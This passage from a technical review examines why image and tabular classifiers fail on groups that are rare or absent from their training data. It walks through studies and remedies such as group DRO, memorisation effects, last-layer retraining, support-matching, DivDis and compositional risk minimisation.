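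The researchers call this trade-off fundamental, though their evidence is a pattern among trained models rather than a proof. Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a model that gets better at detecting the illness itself can improve on both measures. A classifier with high precision can also still fail on a missing group. On the earlier test set with only 20 purple fours among 1,000 digits, the classifier that calls every purple digit a two has a precision of 97% for "two" and 100% for "four", but it misclassifies all 20 purple fours.

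### Employment and disability in census data

Kehrenberg and colleagues also tested a missing group in a table of personal records instead of images. They used answers to a US census survey from Florida in 2018, with employment as the label and a declared disability as the attribute. They removed every employed person with a declared disability from the training set:

| | Not employed | Employed |
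|---|---|---|
| **Declared disability** | 16,011 | 0 |
| **No declared disability** | 39,475 | 57,994 |

The separate deployment set contained all four groups. Of the 7,893 people in it with a declared disability, 3,378 (43%) had a job, so a classifier that learned "disability means not employed" would be wrong about many of them.

The results are available only as box plots, so the exact figure for ERM is unknown. Across all the methods, average accuracy was roughly between 72% and 77%, while worst-group accuracy ranged from about 20% to 70%. Average accuracy varied so little because the missing group makes up only 9.4% of the deployment set. A 50-point change in that group's recall moves average accuracy by less than five points.

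### More images or more combinations

In all these tests, one or more combinations were missing from an otherwise fixed data set. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) instead varied how many combinations the training data included. They trained image networks from scratch to identify both an object and the viewing angle. One of their data sets has five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, giving 25 combinations. Others have toy vehicles on a turntable or MNIST digits in different positions and sizes.

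They reserved one combination from each row and column of the grid for testing and trained networks on varying numbers of the rest. The total number of training images stayed the same, so a network that saw more combinations saw fewer images of each. As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on the reserved combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on the training combinations fell somewhat.

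The design makes it possible to calculate how the shortcut weakens. Suppose that each property has $n$ values, and that each value occurs equally often with $k$ values of the other property. Knowing the angle then leaves $k$ possible car models out of $n$, so the information that one property gives about the other is

$$I = \log_2 \frac{n}{k}$$

For five car models, the mutual information between angle and car model is 2.3 bits at $k = 1$, where the two are completely correlated, and 0.3 bits at $k = 4$. Adding combinations makes the angle less predictive of the car model, even though the reserved combinations are still missing.

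Madan and colleagues also compared a single network that learned both tasks with two separate networks. The separate networks did much better on the reserved combinations, although the single network did as well or slightly better on the combinations from training. Doubling the width of the single network made little difference, so the separate networks' advantage didn't come from having more units. The researchers attribute it to specialisation, since more units in the separate networks responded to a particular car model from any angle, or to a particular angle for any car model. A network that has to output the angle must keep information about it, which may make it harder to recognise the car from any angle.

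In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied both the number of images and the number of combinations. They first trained networks on grids in which each property had three values and each value appeared in two combinations. Accuracy was close to 100% on the combinations seen in training, but on unseen ones, digit recognition in coloured MNIST fell by about 78 percentage points. On every data set, accuracy fell much less for at least one property, with drops as small as 3 points for the orientation of a shape. These uneven drops are consistent with networks relying on whichever property is easier to learn. The correlation between properties was stronger than in the experiment with purple fours, at 0.58 bits compared with 0.25 bits for three equal groups.

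Increasing the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images on two of the data sets still left drops of 60 to 80 points on unseen combinations. But in this test each value of either property occurred in only one combination, so the two properties were completely correlated and more images of the same kind could not help. The result is less informative about data with a single missing group.

Increasing the number of combinations worked much better. With fewer than 10% of the combinations in training, accuracy on the unseen ones was no better than chance. With 25% to 75%, it reached 60% to 80%, and above 75% it exceeded 90% on most of the data sets. Uselis and colleagues chose the version of each network that did best on the test set, so a developer without examples of the unseen combinations should expect lower scores. Poor model selection is therefore unlikely to explain the failures at low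 coverage.

The networks that did well also represented images differently. Each image's representation was close to a sum of two vectors, one for each property, such as one for "purple" and one for "four". Uselis and colleagues proved that if this structure is exact and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is correct on all the other combinations.

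Their guarantee doesn't cover the example with purple fours, because two combinations per value would fill the whole two-by-two grid. An additive representation does, however, determine the score that a linear classifier gives to a purple four:

$$\text{score}_{\text{purple 4}} = \text{score}_{\text{green 4}} + \text{score}_{\text{purple 2}} - \text{score}_{\text{green 2}}$$

Suppose positive scores mean "four", green fours score $+1$, and green twos score $-1$. The classifier gets purple fours right only if purple twos score above $-2$. Nothing in ERM keeps their score above this limit, since lowering it always reduces the training loss a little further. In the earlier calculation with one untidy purple two, well-written purple twos scored $-2.1$, just below the limit.

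## Rare groups compared with absent ones

One purple four in the training set would work against this, because its loss would rise as the score for purple digits fell. But a network with millions of adjustable numbers can also lower that loss by memorizing that one image, while still classifying every other purple digit as a two. Whether a few examples are enough to correct the predictions for a whole group therefore depends on how the network fits them.

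### Eight training images

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image networks from random weights on small data sets with some very rare groups:

- **Squares:** artificial images of a small red square. The label is whether the square is dark or bright, and the attribute is the brightness of the background.
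- **Smiling:** CelebA faces with a watermark in the corner. The attribute is how opaque the watermark is.
- **Blond:** CelebA faces again, with blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The attribute is the hospital, which affects the colour of the image.
- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles, with maturity as the label and size as the attribute.

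The first four data sets each had 800 training images, with eight in every rare group. Follicles kept its natural proportions, so its smallest group had 93 training images.

The first four also came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one attribute value and 98% of the other class had the opposite value, so two groups were rare and the correlation between attribute and label was 0.96. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split and only one group was rare. This version matches the running example with a few purple fours put back: 200 green twos, 200 purple twos, 392 green fours and 8 purple fours. Its correlation is 0.55, close to the 0.58 in the digit experiment of Kehrenberg and colleagues.

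| Data set | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average over groups, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100 | 1.8 | 51.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100 | 12.0 | 68.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 12.5 | 7.3 | 51.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 100 | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 100 | 38.2 | 72.7 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 100 | 40.6 | 76.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100 | 9.2 | 55.3 |
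| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100 | 42.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 49.4 | 48.1 | 72.5 |

In seven of the nine cases the network classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones, but its accuracy on new members of the worst group ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%. In three of those seven, that accuracy collapsed almost completely. The symmetric Smiling network also collapsed, but it had not memorised the eight training images in its worst group, since it got only one of them right.

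The average over groups was higher in every asymmetric version, as expected when one group fails instead of two. Worst-group accuracy rose a lot on Camelyon17, somewhat on Squares and hardly at all on Blond, and it fell on Smiling. Delzer and Bender trained only one network per version, so small differences are weak evidence. The Blond networks did comparatively well on their rare groups, probably because gender is harder to detect than a watermark or a bright background.

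The study has no version with zero rare images, so it doesn't show how much the eight images helped. For a rough comparison, Li and colleagues' ordinary classifier scored 33.9% on blond men and non-blond women without training on any images of either group, though its training set was more than a hundred times larger.

### How a network memorises exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave the usual explanation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. An overparameterised model has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds, giving the rare groups extra weight. As the models grew, average accuracy rose but worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the smallest network reached 74.4% on its worst group, while the largest networks fitted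 the training data perfectly and scored below 40%.

A small model can't memorise the upweighted exceptions one by one, so it has to learn a pattern that covers them. But a large model can use the attribute for most examples and memorise the rest from incidental details. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution needs the least memorising.

In the running example, which rule requires less memorisation depends on the number of exceptions. Suppose there are 1,000 green twos, 1,000 purple twos, 1,000 green fours and $m$ purple fours, and untidy handwriting makes shape misleading 10% of the time. A model that uses shape has to memorise $300 + 0.1m$ images. A model that uses shape for green digits and calls all purple digits twos has to memorise $200 + m$. With eight purple fours, that is about 301 images against 208, and the wrong rule requires less memorisation until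 there are about 111 purple fours. If shape misleads only 1% of the time, the break-even point is about 10. If shape never misleads, the shape rule requires less memorisation with even one purple four. These counts leave out ease of learning, which also favours colour.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many noise inputs that it can use for memorising. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions and $\sigma^2$ the size of the noise vectors. The cheapest classifier that fits the data with the attribute, and without the core feature, has squared weights of at most

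$$\gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}$$

and any classifier that fits the data without the attribute has squared weights of at least

$$\frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

where the $\gamma$s are positive constants. Gradient descent tends towards small weights, so it uses the attribute when exceptions are few. In their theorem the large model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a model without noise inputs gets less than a quarter wrong. The conditions are extreme, with at least 100 exceptions and about 2,000 times as many ordinary examples, and an attribute much less noisy than the core feature.

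At $n_{\min} = 0$ the first bound shrinks to a constant, so memorisation can't cause the failure on an absent group. It does explain why adding a few examples from that group may not fix the failure.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looked directly for memorised images. He expected blurring to change a network's answer on images it had memorised, so he blurred every Waterbirds training image and tested a fully trained network on the results. The answer changed for about 70% of the images in each rare group, against 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. When he gave the images whose answers changed more weight in a second round of training, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, not far below the 85.8% he got with true group labels.

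This result comes from one run on one data set. It shows that the network needs fine detail to get the rare images right, which is consistent with memorisation but doesn't establish it. Blurring removes the fine detail of the bird but leaves the colour and layout of the background, so a network that had properly recognised a waterbird on land by its beak would also change its answer.

### Group DRO and smaller training sets

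Memorisation also explains a puzzle about group DRO, which failed when Sagawa and colleagues first applied it to large networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
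3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

Groups on which the network does badly gain weight and so have more influence on its training. With four equal weights and $\eta = 0.1$, for example, a loss of 3 raises a group's weight from 0.25 to 0.31. But once the network has memorised every rare image, all the losses are near zero, so the group weights and the network hardly change.

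The solution was to keep the network from fitting every training example. One way is to penalize large weights, and Sagawa and colleagues made this penalty 10,000 times stronger than usual on Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger on CelebA. Another way is to stop training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO |
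|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, to convergence | 60.0 | similar | 41.1 | similar |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

When a network can't fit every training image, training with ERM produces errors mainly in the rare groups, because they barely affect the average loss. With the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 35.7% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

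The ERM results on Waterbirds are also evidence that the network did more than memorise its rare training images. Accuracy on unseen birds in the worst group was 6.7% with early stopping and 60.0% after full training. If the network had fitted the rare images only by their individual quirks, this accuracy would not have risen. Some of the gain probably comes from longer training in general, but the network also seems to have learned something from fitting the rare images that applies to new ones.

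Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. This gives small groups more weight in training, and it raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA.

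A cruder remedy is to discard data until every group is as small as the smallest. In the work on overparameterisation, this kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training images, yet a large network trained on them reached 84.9% on its worst group, better than the best reweighted model. Reweighting has no lasting effect on a model that can fit everything, because training reaches the same maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights. Deleting images, by contrast, changes how many a model must memorise under each rule. With eight digits left in each group, a model would need to memorise about 3 images if it used shape and about 10 if it used colour. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by training on a tenth of the images, chosen without group labels.

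Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to their already biased networks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 50.3% on symmetric Squares and from 1.0% to 42.7% on asymmetric Smiling, so eight images can contain a good deal of information that ERM doesn't use. On symmetric Smiling, however, accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%, and on both versions of Blond it rose by less than three points. Eight images are too few to represent blond men well. The validation sets also had only two images per rare group, so the choice of when to stop training depended partly on luck.

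### What the network learns without the group

A network can fail on a group because it never learned the core feature or because it learned the feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished between these two causes. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, then tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. The counts in the second column assume that all versions had the same number of waterbirds.

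| Background matches bird | Waterbirds on land in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 550 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 56 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The third column comes closest in these studies to showing how accuracy changes as the number of exceptions falls to zero. Going from no exceptions to a few dozen adds 35 points, and the next 500 or so waterbirds on land add another 18. So the first examples matter most, though the number of landbirds on water changes at the same time. Mahajan and colleagues got almost the same figure at zero, 38.3%, when they deleted only the waterbirds on land.

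Three data points don't show where between 0 and 56 the improvement happens. Eight images helped little on Squares and Smiling, but those networks weren't pretrained. A clearer answer would require training the same network with zero, one, two, four, eight and more examples of the group, which none of these studies did.

The last column hardly changes. Even the network trained without birds on the "wrong" background could recognise birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. Pretraining on ImageNet may account for much of this, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without it, on images with an easy digit (0 or 1) on top and a harder picture below. When the digit and the harder picture were perfectly correlated, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then froze the network and trained only a new final layer, using data with all groups in equal numbers. This gave high accuracy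 on the missing groups when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing. For cars and trucks, it did so only if at least 1% of the original training images broke the correlation.

This qualifies Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore the complex cue. Their networks' answers did not depend on it, but the layers below the output can still contain information about it. Shape information is even more likely to be available for purple fours, since the digit networks already used shape on green digits.

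Kirichenko and colleagues turned the test into a remedy called deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced data set. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on skin photographs with one group missing from the training data. Nearly half the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. After retraining with 60 images from each group, accuracy on malignant images with a patch rose from 65.0% to 98.6%.

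There are two reasons to doubt that this is the complete repair it appears to be. First, accuracy on malignant images without a patch was 64.4% before retraining, so the missing combination had not been a special problem. Second, the researchers had to paste the patches onto the malignant images, and the retrained layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes, by 13 and 18 points. Le and colleagues also found individual units that responded to the lesion when it was alone but responded to the patch instead when there was one, and retraining kept some of these units.

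Retraining on images that the network has already memorised works less well. When Delzer and Bender retrained on the same eight training images per group, worst-group accuracy on symmetric Squares rose only from 1.8% to 4.8%. The network already classified all 32 images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On Follicles, where each group had 93 images and some were still misclassified, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

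Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM's features suffice only for some kinds of shift, because rebalancing the final classifier's data did not help with unseen groups in their survey. But they drew the balanced samples from training data without those groups, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues supplied the missing groups when they retrained. A final classifier can fail on a group because the features are poor or because its training data lacked that group, and the survey doesn't distinguish these causes. The car-and-truck experiment is better evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion, because balanced data did not recover the core feature there.

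### Remedies at zero examples

Most of these remedies need at least one image of the group. Reweighting and group DRO act only on groups that have training examples, and the adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ would divide by zero because $n_g$ is zero for an absent group. A blur test would have no images from the group to flag, and cutting every group to the size of the smallest would delete the whole training set. Last-layer retraining works only if somebody finds or makes examples of the group, and the group is then no longer absent from the developer's data.

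Two other approaches in Delzer and Bender's comparison can still be used when a group is empty. One estimates which direction in the network's internal features corresponds to the attribute, then makes the network less sensitive to that direction. The estimate needs only one class that occurs with both attribute values. For example, if the data contains both purple and green twos, the approach can run without any purple fours. It can't run under complete correlation, where each class occurs with only one attribute value.

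The other, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters training images until the network changes its prediction. A judge then checks whether the true label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. This can fill groups that were empty, even under complete correlation. With eight rare images, the method raised worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Smiling from 1.0% to 84.4%, but it lowered accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17 from 42.1% to 36.2%. The judge was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert, so the method's information about the rare group came from outside the biased training set.

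## Repairs as tests of the explanation

If networks misclassify purple fours because the training set contains no information about them, supplying that information should fix the problem. Researchers have supplied unlabelled images that include the missing group, an assumption about how labels and attributes combine, and labels for the group itself. Some repairs failed even though the right images were available, which helps distinguish a lack of information from a failure to use it.

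### Matching an unlabelled deployment set

Kehrenberg and colleagues assume that the developer also has a deployment set of unlabelled images that contains every group. These could be the same images that the model has to classify in use. In the digit experiment, purple fours were the rarest group in this set, at roughly 9% of the images.

Their method, adversarial support-matching, trains an encoder whose output doesn't reveal whether an image came from the training set or the deployment set. Purple fours occur only in the deployment set, so the encoder has to make them look like something that the training set does contain. Training repeats these steps:

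1. Draw a set of images, called a bag, from the deployment set, with equal numbers from all four groups. For the digits, a bag held 256 images.
2. Draw a bag of the same size from the training set. Where the first bag has purple fours, this one has extra green fours. The general rule is to replace a missing combination with examples that have the same label.
3. Turn every image into a representation, plus a separate short code for its attribute.
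4. Give each bag of representations to a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that the bag came from the deployment set.
5. Adjust the discriminator to make it more accurate, and the encoder to make the discriminator less accurate.

Two further tasks stop the encoder from discarding everything. A decoder has to rebuild each image from its representation and attribute code, and a simple classifier has to predict the labels of the training images from the representation alone. The encoder can put the colour that the decoder needs in the attribute code instead of the representation.

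The substitution rule in step 2 determines what the encoder learns. Write $D_g$ for the distribution of representations in group $g$. The discriminator can do no better than chance on single representations when the two bags have the same overall distribution:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(D_{\text{green 2}} + D_{\text{purple 2}} + D_{\text{green 4}} + D_{\text{purple 4}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(D_{\text{green 2}} + D_{\text{purple 2}} + 2D_{\text{green 4}}\right)$$

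Most of the terms cancel and leave $D_{\text{purple 4}} = D_{\text{green 4}}$. A classifier that has learned from labels to recognise green fours will then recognise purple ones equally well. If the developer filled the gap with extra purple twos instead, the same calculation would give $D_{\text{purple 4}} = D_{\text{purple 2}}$, and the representation would encode the rule "purple means two".

The method adds unlabelled images, and its substitution rule also adds the information that a purple four belongs with other fours and not with other purple digits. This is consistent with the impossibility argument of Ben-David and colleagues, in which unlabelled purple fours alone aren't enough to determine which labelling the developer intends.

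Step 1 doesn't need group labels for the deployment set, because Kehrenberg and colleagues use clusters instead. An algorithm guided by the labelled training groups sorts the unlabelled images into four clusters, and each bag takes equal numbers from every cluster. Nobody has to know which group each cluster corresponds to. On the digits, the clusters were 96% accurate on average. The table compares this method with drawing from the deployment set at random and with balancing the bags by the true groups, which a developer wouldn't know.

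| How the deployment bags were balanced | Average accuracy | Worst-attribute accuracy | True-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| By clusters | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| By true groups | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.99 |

With clusters, the networks recognised nearly all purple fours without any labelled examples of them, while ERM recognised almost none. Random draws were less reliable, and one of those 30 runs did worse than the standard methods.

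In the 2022 version, Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate the repair with plots of the representations from a successful run. After 450 training steps, the four groups formed four clusters, and the purple twos and purple fours were closer to each other than to the green digits of the same shape. After 12,000 steps, there were two clusters, one for each digit, with the colours mixed evenly in each.

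### Failures with the right images available

When Kehrenberg and colleagues kept the same images and balancing but gave the discriminator one representation at a time instead of a whole bag, worst-attribute accuracy on the digits fell to just above ERM's 0.511. On NICO++, a collection of images of objects in different environments, this version did far worse than the ordinary methods in most of its five runs. Extra unlabelled images are therefore not enough by themselves.

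The two versions have the same ideal solution in theory, because the equation above concerns single representations. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that bags make training better behaved. One likely reason is that bags provide a stronger signal. Before the encoder has hidden anything, a discriminator that receives single images from balanced bags can be right at most 62.5% of the time, since only purple fours identify the deployment set with certainty, while one that receives a whole bag can be right every time. Attention maps show that the discriminator gave the most weight to images from the missing group.

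Using the wrong number of clusters also hurt the results. When the researchers asked for six or eight clusters instead of four, the images of the missing group mostly filled the additional clusters. If purple fours fill three of six clusters, for example, they make up half of every deployment bag, and fours of both colours make up two thirds. Training bags are always half fours, so the encoder can match the two kinds of bag only by making some fours look like twos.

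The same reasoning may explain why random draws worked as well as they did. Once the encoder has removed colour, the bags match if they contain the same share of fours. About 52% of the digits in the deployment set were fours, and 48% of the deployment images in the face experiment showed a smile, so random bags already had nearly the right mix of labels. A deployment set with 5% fours would be a harder test of the unbalanced version.

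### Smiling faces and GEORGE

For the faces, Kehrenberg and colleagues again removed each combination of gender and expression in turn. The table gives worst-attribute accuracy.

| Missing group | Support-matching, no balancing | Support-matching, clusters | Support-matching, true groups | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.76 |
| Smiling men | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.902 | 0.84 |
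| Non-smiling women | 0.854 | 0.882 | 0.908 | 0.78 |
| Non-smiling men | 0.80 | 0.798 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Without balancing, support-matching beat ERM by 9 to 12 points. Balancing with clusters improved on that only when non-smiling women were missing, and made the result 3.5 points worse when smiling women were missing. The clustering algorithm put only about 60% of the missing group's images in the right cluster, compared with 96% overall for the digits, so it was least accurate on the group that the method most needed it to find.

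GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2020, was designed to find hidden subgroups in a fully labelled training set and then protect the worst-performing ones with group DRO. Kehrenberg and colleagues adapted it to guess the label and attribute of every deployment image from clusters, and then ran group DRO as if those guesses were true. For three of the four missing groups, one of the five runs did no better than chance. If those runs scored about 0.5, the other four averaged between about 0.79 and 0.85, which is close to support-matching. A bad cluster in GEORGE gives the classifier wrong labels to learn from, whereas in support-matching it only distorts the bags, because clusters are used only to decide how often to draw each image.

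On NICO++, support-matching raised worst-group accuracy only slightly, from 0.44 with ERM to 0.48, whether or not the bags were balanced. Deliberately corrupting up to 60% of the group labels used for balancing also made no significant difference. A repair had little room to improve accuracy there, since even labelled images from every group had barely helped ERM.

### Two rules that the images cannot separate

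Support-matching became unreliable when all purple digits were missing from the training set. The training bags then contain only green digits, and the matching condition reduces to

$$D_{\text{purple 2}} + D_{\text{purple 4}} = D_{\text{green 2}} + D_{\text{green 4}}$$

The encoder can satisfy this by making purple twos look like green twos and purple fours like green fours. It can also swap the digits, making purple twos look like green fours and purple fours like green twos, and the discriminator would not detect the swap. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that only the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions works against the swap. In 30 runs the median accuracy was high, but there were many extreme outliers. Reconstructed images suggest that the outliers came from the swapped solution.

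Complete correlation leads to a similar ambiguity. With only purple twos and green fours in training, the condition is $D_{\text{green 2}} + D_{\text{purple 4}} = D_{\text{purple 2}} + D_{\text{green 4}}$. This allows green twos to be matched with purple twos, which is right, or with green fours, which amounts to classifying by colour. When only one group was missing, one equation could determine the single unknown distribution, but here two distributions are unknown, so matching the bags isn't enough.

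*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes learning both rules and choosing between them afterwards. The method, DivDis, trains one network with two output layers, or heads, to each classify the labelled training images correctly. Training also minimises the mutual information between the two heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the target population, which pushes those predictions towards statistical independence. An optional loss term keeps each head's share of "two" and "four" answers near an expected value.

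Independence between heads is a better aim than disagreement. If one head used colour and another always gave the opposite answer on the unlabelled images, they would disagree everywhere, but both would depend on colour. Each head's answer would determine the other's, so their mutual information would be one bit, the same as for two identical heads.

In the digit example, this condition identifies the right pair. Purple twos and green fours have known labels, so a rule that depends only on digit and colour is free to choose its answers for green twos and purple fours, which leaves four possible rules:

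| Rule | Green twos | Purple fours |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | two | four |
| Colour | four | two |
| "Two" for both unseen groups | two | two |
| "Four" for both unseen groups | four | four |

If the unlabelled images contain all four groups in equal numbers, the shape rule and the colour rule agree on half of the images, and knowing one rule's answer doesn't help predict the other's. They are the only pair of rules in the table that is independent in this way.

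In the second stage, the method by default picks the 16 unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, a person labels them, and the method keeps the more accurate head. A person could instead choose between the heads by looking at which part of a training image each one responds to, which takes no extra labels.

To test this, Lee and colleagues trained on a version of Waterbirds that contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Using the same kind of labels to choose the better network of such a pair raised accuracy only to 36.0%, apparently because both networks had learned much the same rule. On the images that combine an easy digit with a car or a truck, existing methods did no better than chance when digit and vehicle were completely correlated in training. DivDis exceeded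 75% and needed only one label to select the right head.

With only four labelled target images, the method also outperformed both ERM with 128 such images added to its training set and last-layer retraining on 128 images. This suggests that the collapse under complete correlation has two parts. First, ordinary training doesn't produce a classifier that uses the core feature, and unlabelled images can correct this. Second, the training labels don't indicate which feature is core, and a few labelled target images can settle that.

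The independence condition can be a weakness when the attribute and the label are also related in the target population. DivDis was tested on the ordinary CelebA benchmark, with blond hair as the label and no group missing. When all the methods could use group labels for tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best competitor. Blond men are rare in that data, so a correct hair classifier and a correct gender classifier would not be independent. Lee and colleagues don't test whether this caused the low score.

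### An assumption that determines the missing group

Mahajan and colleagues use no images of the missing group at all. Their method, compositional risk minimisation or CRM, instead assumes that the probability of an image $x$ in a group with label $y$ and attribute value $a$ has the form

$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)} \exp\left(-E_y(x) - E_a(x)\right)$$

The function $E_y$ measures how well the image fits the label, and $E_a$ measures how well it fits the attribute value. Both are called energies, and a lower energy means a better fit. $Z$ is a constant for each group that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each energy can be arbitrarily complicated, but there is no energy for the combination of label and attribute. If waterbirds on land looked different in some way that neither "waterbird" nor "land" could account for, the assumption would be false.

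To see what follows from it, write each group as four numbers that record, in order, whether it has waterbirds, landbirds, water and land. Suppose that waterbirds on land are missing:

$$\underbrace{(1,0,1,0)}_{\text{waterbird, water}} + \underbrace{(0,1,0,1)}_{\text{landbird, land}} - \underbrace{(0,1,1,0)}_{\text{landbird, water}} = \underbrace{(1,0,0,1)}_{\text{waterbird, land}}$$

Because the energies add in the same way, any image's total energy as a waterbird on land equals its energy as a waterbird on water, plus its energy as a landbird on land, minus its energy as a landbird on water. Three of the four groups therefore determine the fourth, apart from a constant. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of groups that such sums can reach the discrete affine hull of the training groups. The weights may be negative but must add up to 1, as $1 + 1 - 1$ does here.

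Their illustration uses points on a plane instead of images. Each group is a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a corner of the square $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, and the cloud at $(-1,-1)$ is missing from training. For a point exactly at the missing centre, the log-probability, leaving out a shared constant, is $-2$ under each of the two neighbouring clouds and $-4$ under the opposite one. Adding the two neighbours' values and subtracting the opposite cloud's gives $-2 - 2 + 4 = 0$, which is the right value for a point at the centre of its own cloud. The best classifier for the three training clouds gives the correct first coordinate of this point a probability of only 47%. When the fourth cloud is included with equal weight, the probability is 88%.

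Two opposite groups aren't enough. If only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are available, the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would have to satisfy

$$\alpha(1,0,1,0) + \beta(0,1,0,1) = (1,0,0,1)$$

The first position requires $\alpha = 1$ and the third requires $\alpha = 0$, so there is no solution. If we add any function $c(x)$ to the energy for "waterbird" and subtract it from the energy for "water", waterbirds on water keep the same total and landbirds on land are unaffected, so the model fits the training data equally well. But the energy of a waterbird on land changes by $c(x)$, so the training data don't determine it. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this holds generally, and that no extrapolation is guaranteed outside the affine hull.

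For two attributes, one can find the affine hull by placing the training groups on a grid and linking any two that share a row or a column. Each linked set determines every group whose row and column both contain a member of the set. The three training groups in the Waterbirds example form one linked set, which determines the fourth group, but two groups in opposite corners would form separate sets and leave the other two undetermined. NICO++ has 60 objects and six environments, so splitting its grid into separate sets while keeping every object and environment represented would take at least 64 missing groups. The data set is missing only 23, so the assumption would determine all of them.

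The number of groups needed grows slowly. With $m$ attributes of $d$ values each, about $2cd(m + 1 + \ln d)$ randomly drawn groups determine all $d^m$ groups with probability at least $1 - 1/c$. For five attributes with ten values each, about 1,660 of the 100,000 groups give a 90% chance of determining them all.

### The bias correction

CRM doesn't try to model the images themselves, which would be very hard. It trains a network to predict the group, using the score

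$$-E_y(x) - E_a(x) + \log p_g - B_g$$

for each group $g$ in the training set, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the data and $B_g$ is a learned number, the bias, that stands in for $\log Z$. The network learns every energy it needs, because each label and each attribute value occurs somewhere in training. It never learns a bias for the missing group. Without the right value, the network could make waterbirds on land far too likely or far too unlikely, however good its energies are.

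In the second step, CRM calculates the bias from the training images. Writing $E_g(x)$ for the sum of the two energies,

$$B^*_g = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\exp(-E_g(x))}{\sum_{g' \in \mathcal{G}^{tr}} \exp\left(-E_{g'}(x) + \log p_{g'} - B_{g'}\right)}\right]$$

where the average runs over the training images. The denominator is proportional to how common an image like $x$ is in training. Dividing by it turns an average over training images into a total over all possible images, which is what $Z$ measures. CRM then uses the new biases, gives every group the same prior probability, and adds up the probabilities of the groups that share a label.

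This is a form of importance weighting, and it requires the training groups to overlap with the missing one. The theory assumes that every group can produce every image, even if the probability is tiny. That is plausible for blurred clouds of points but much less so for cleanly coloured digits, where no training image resembles a purple four.
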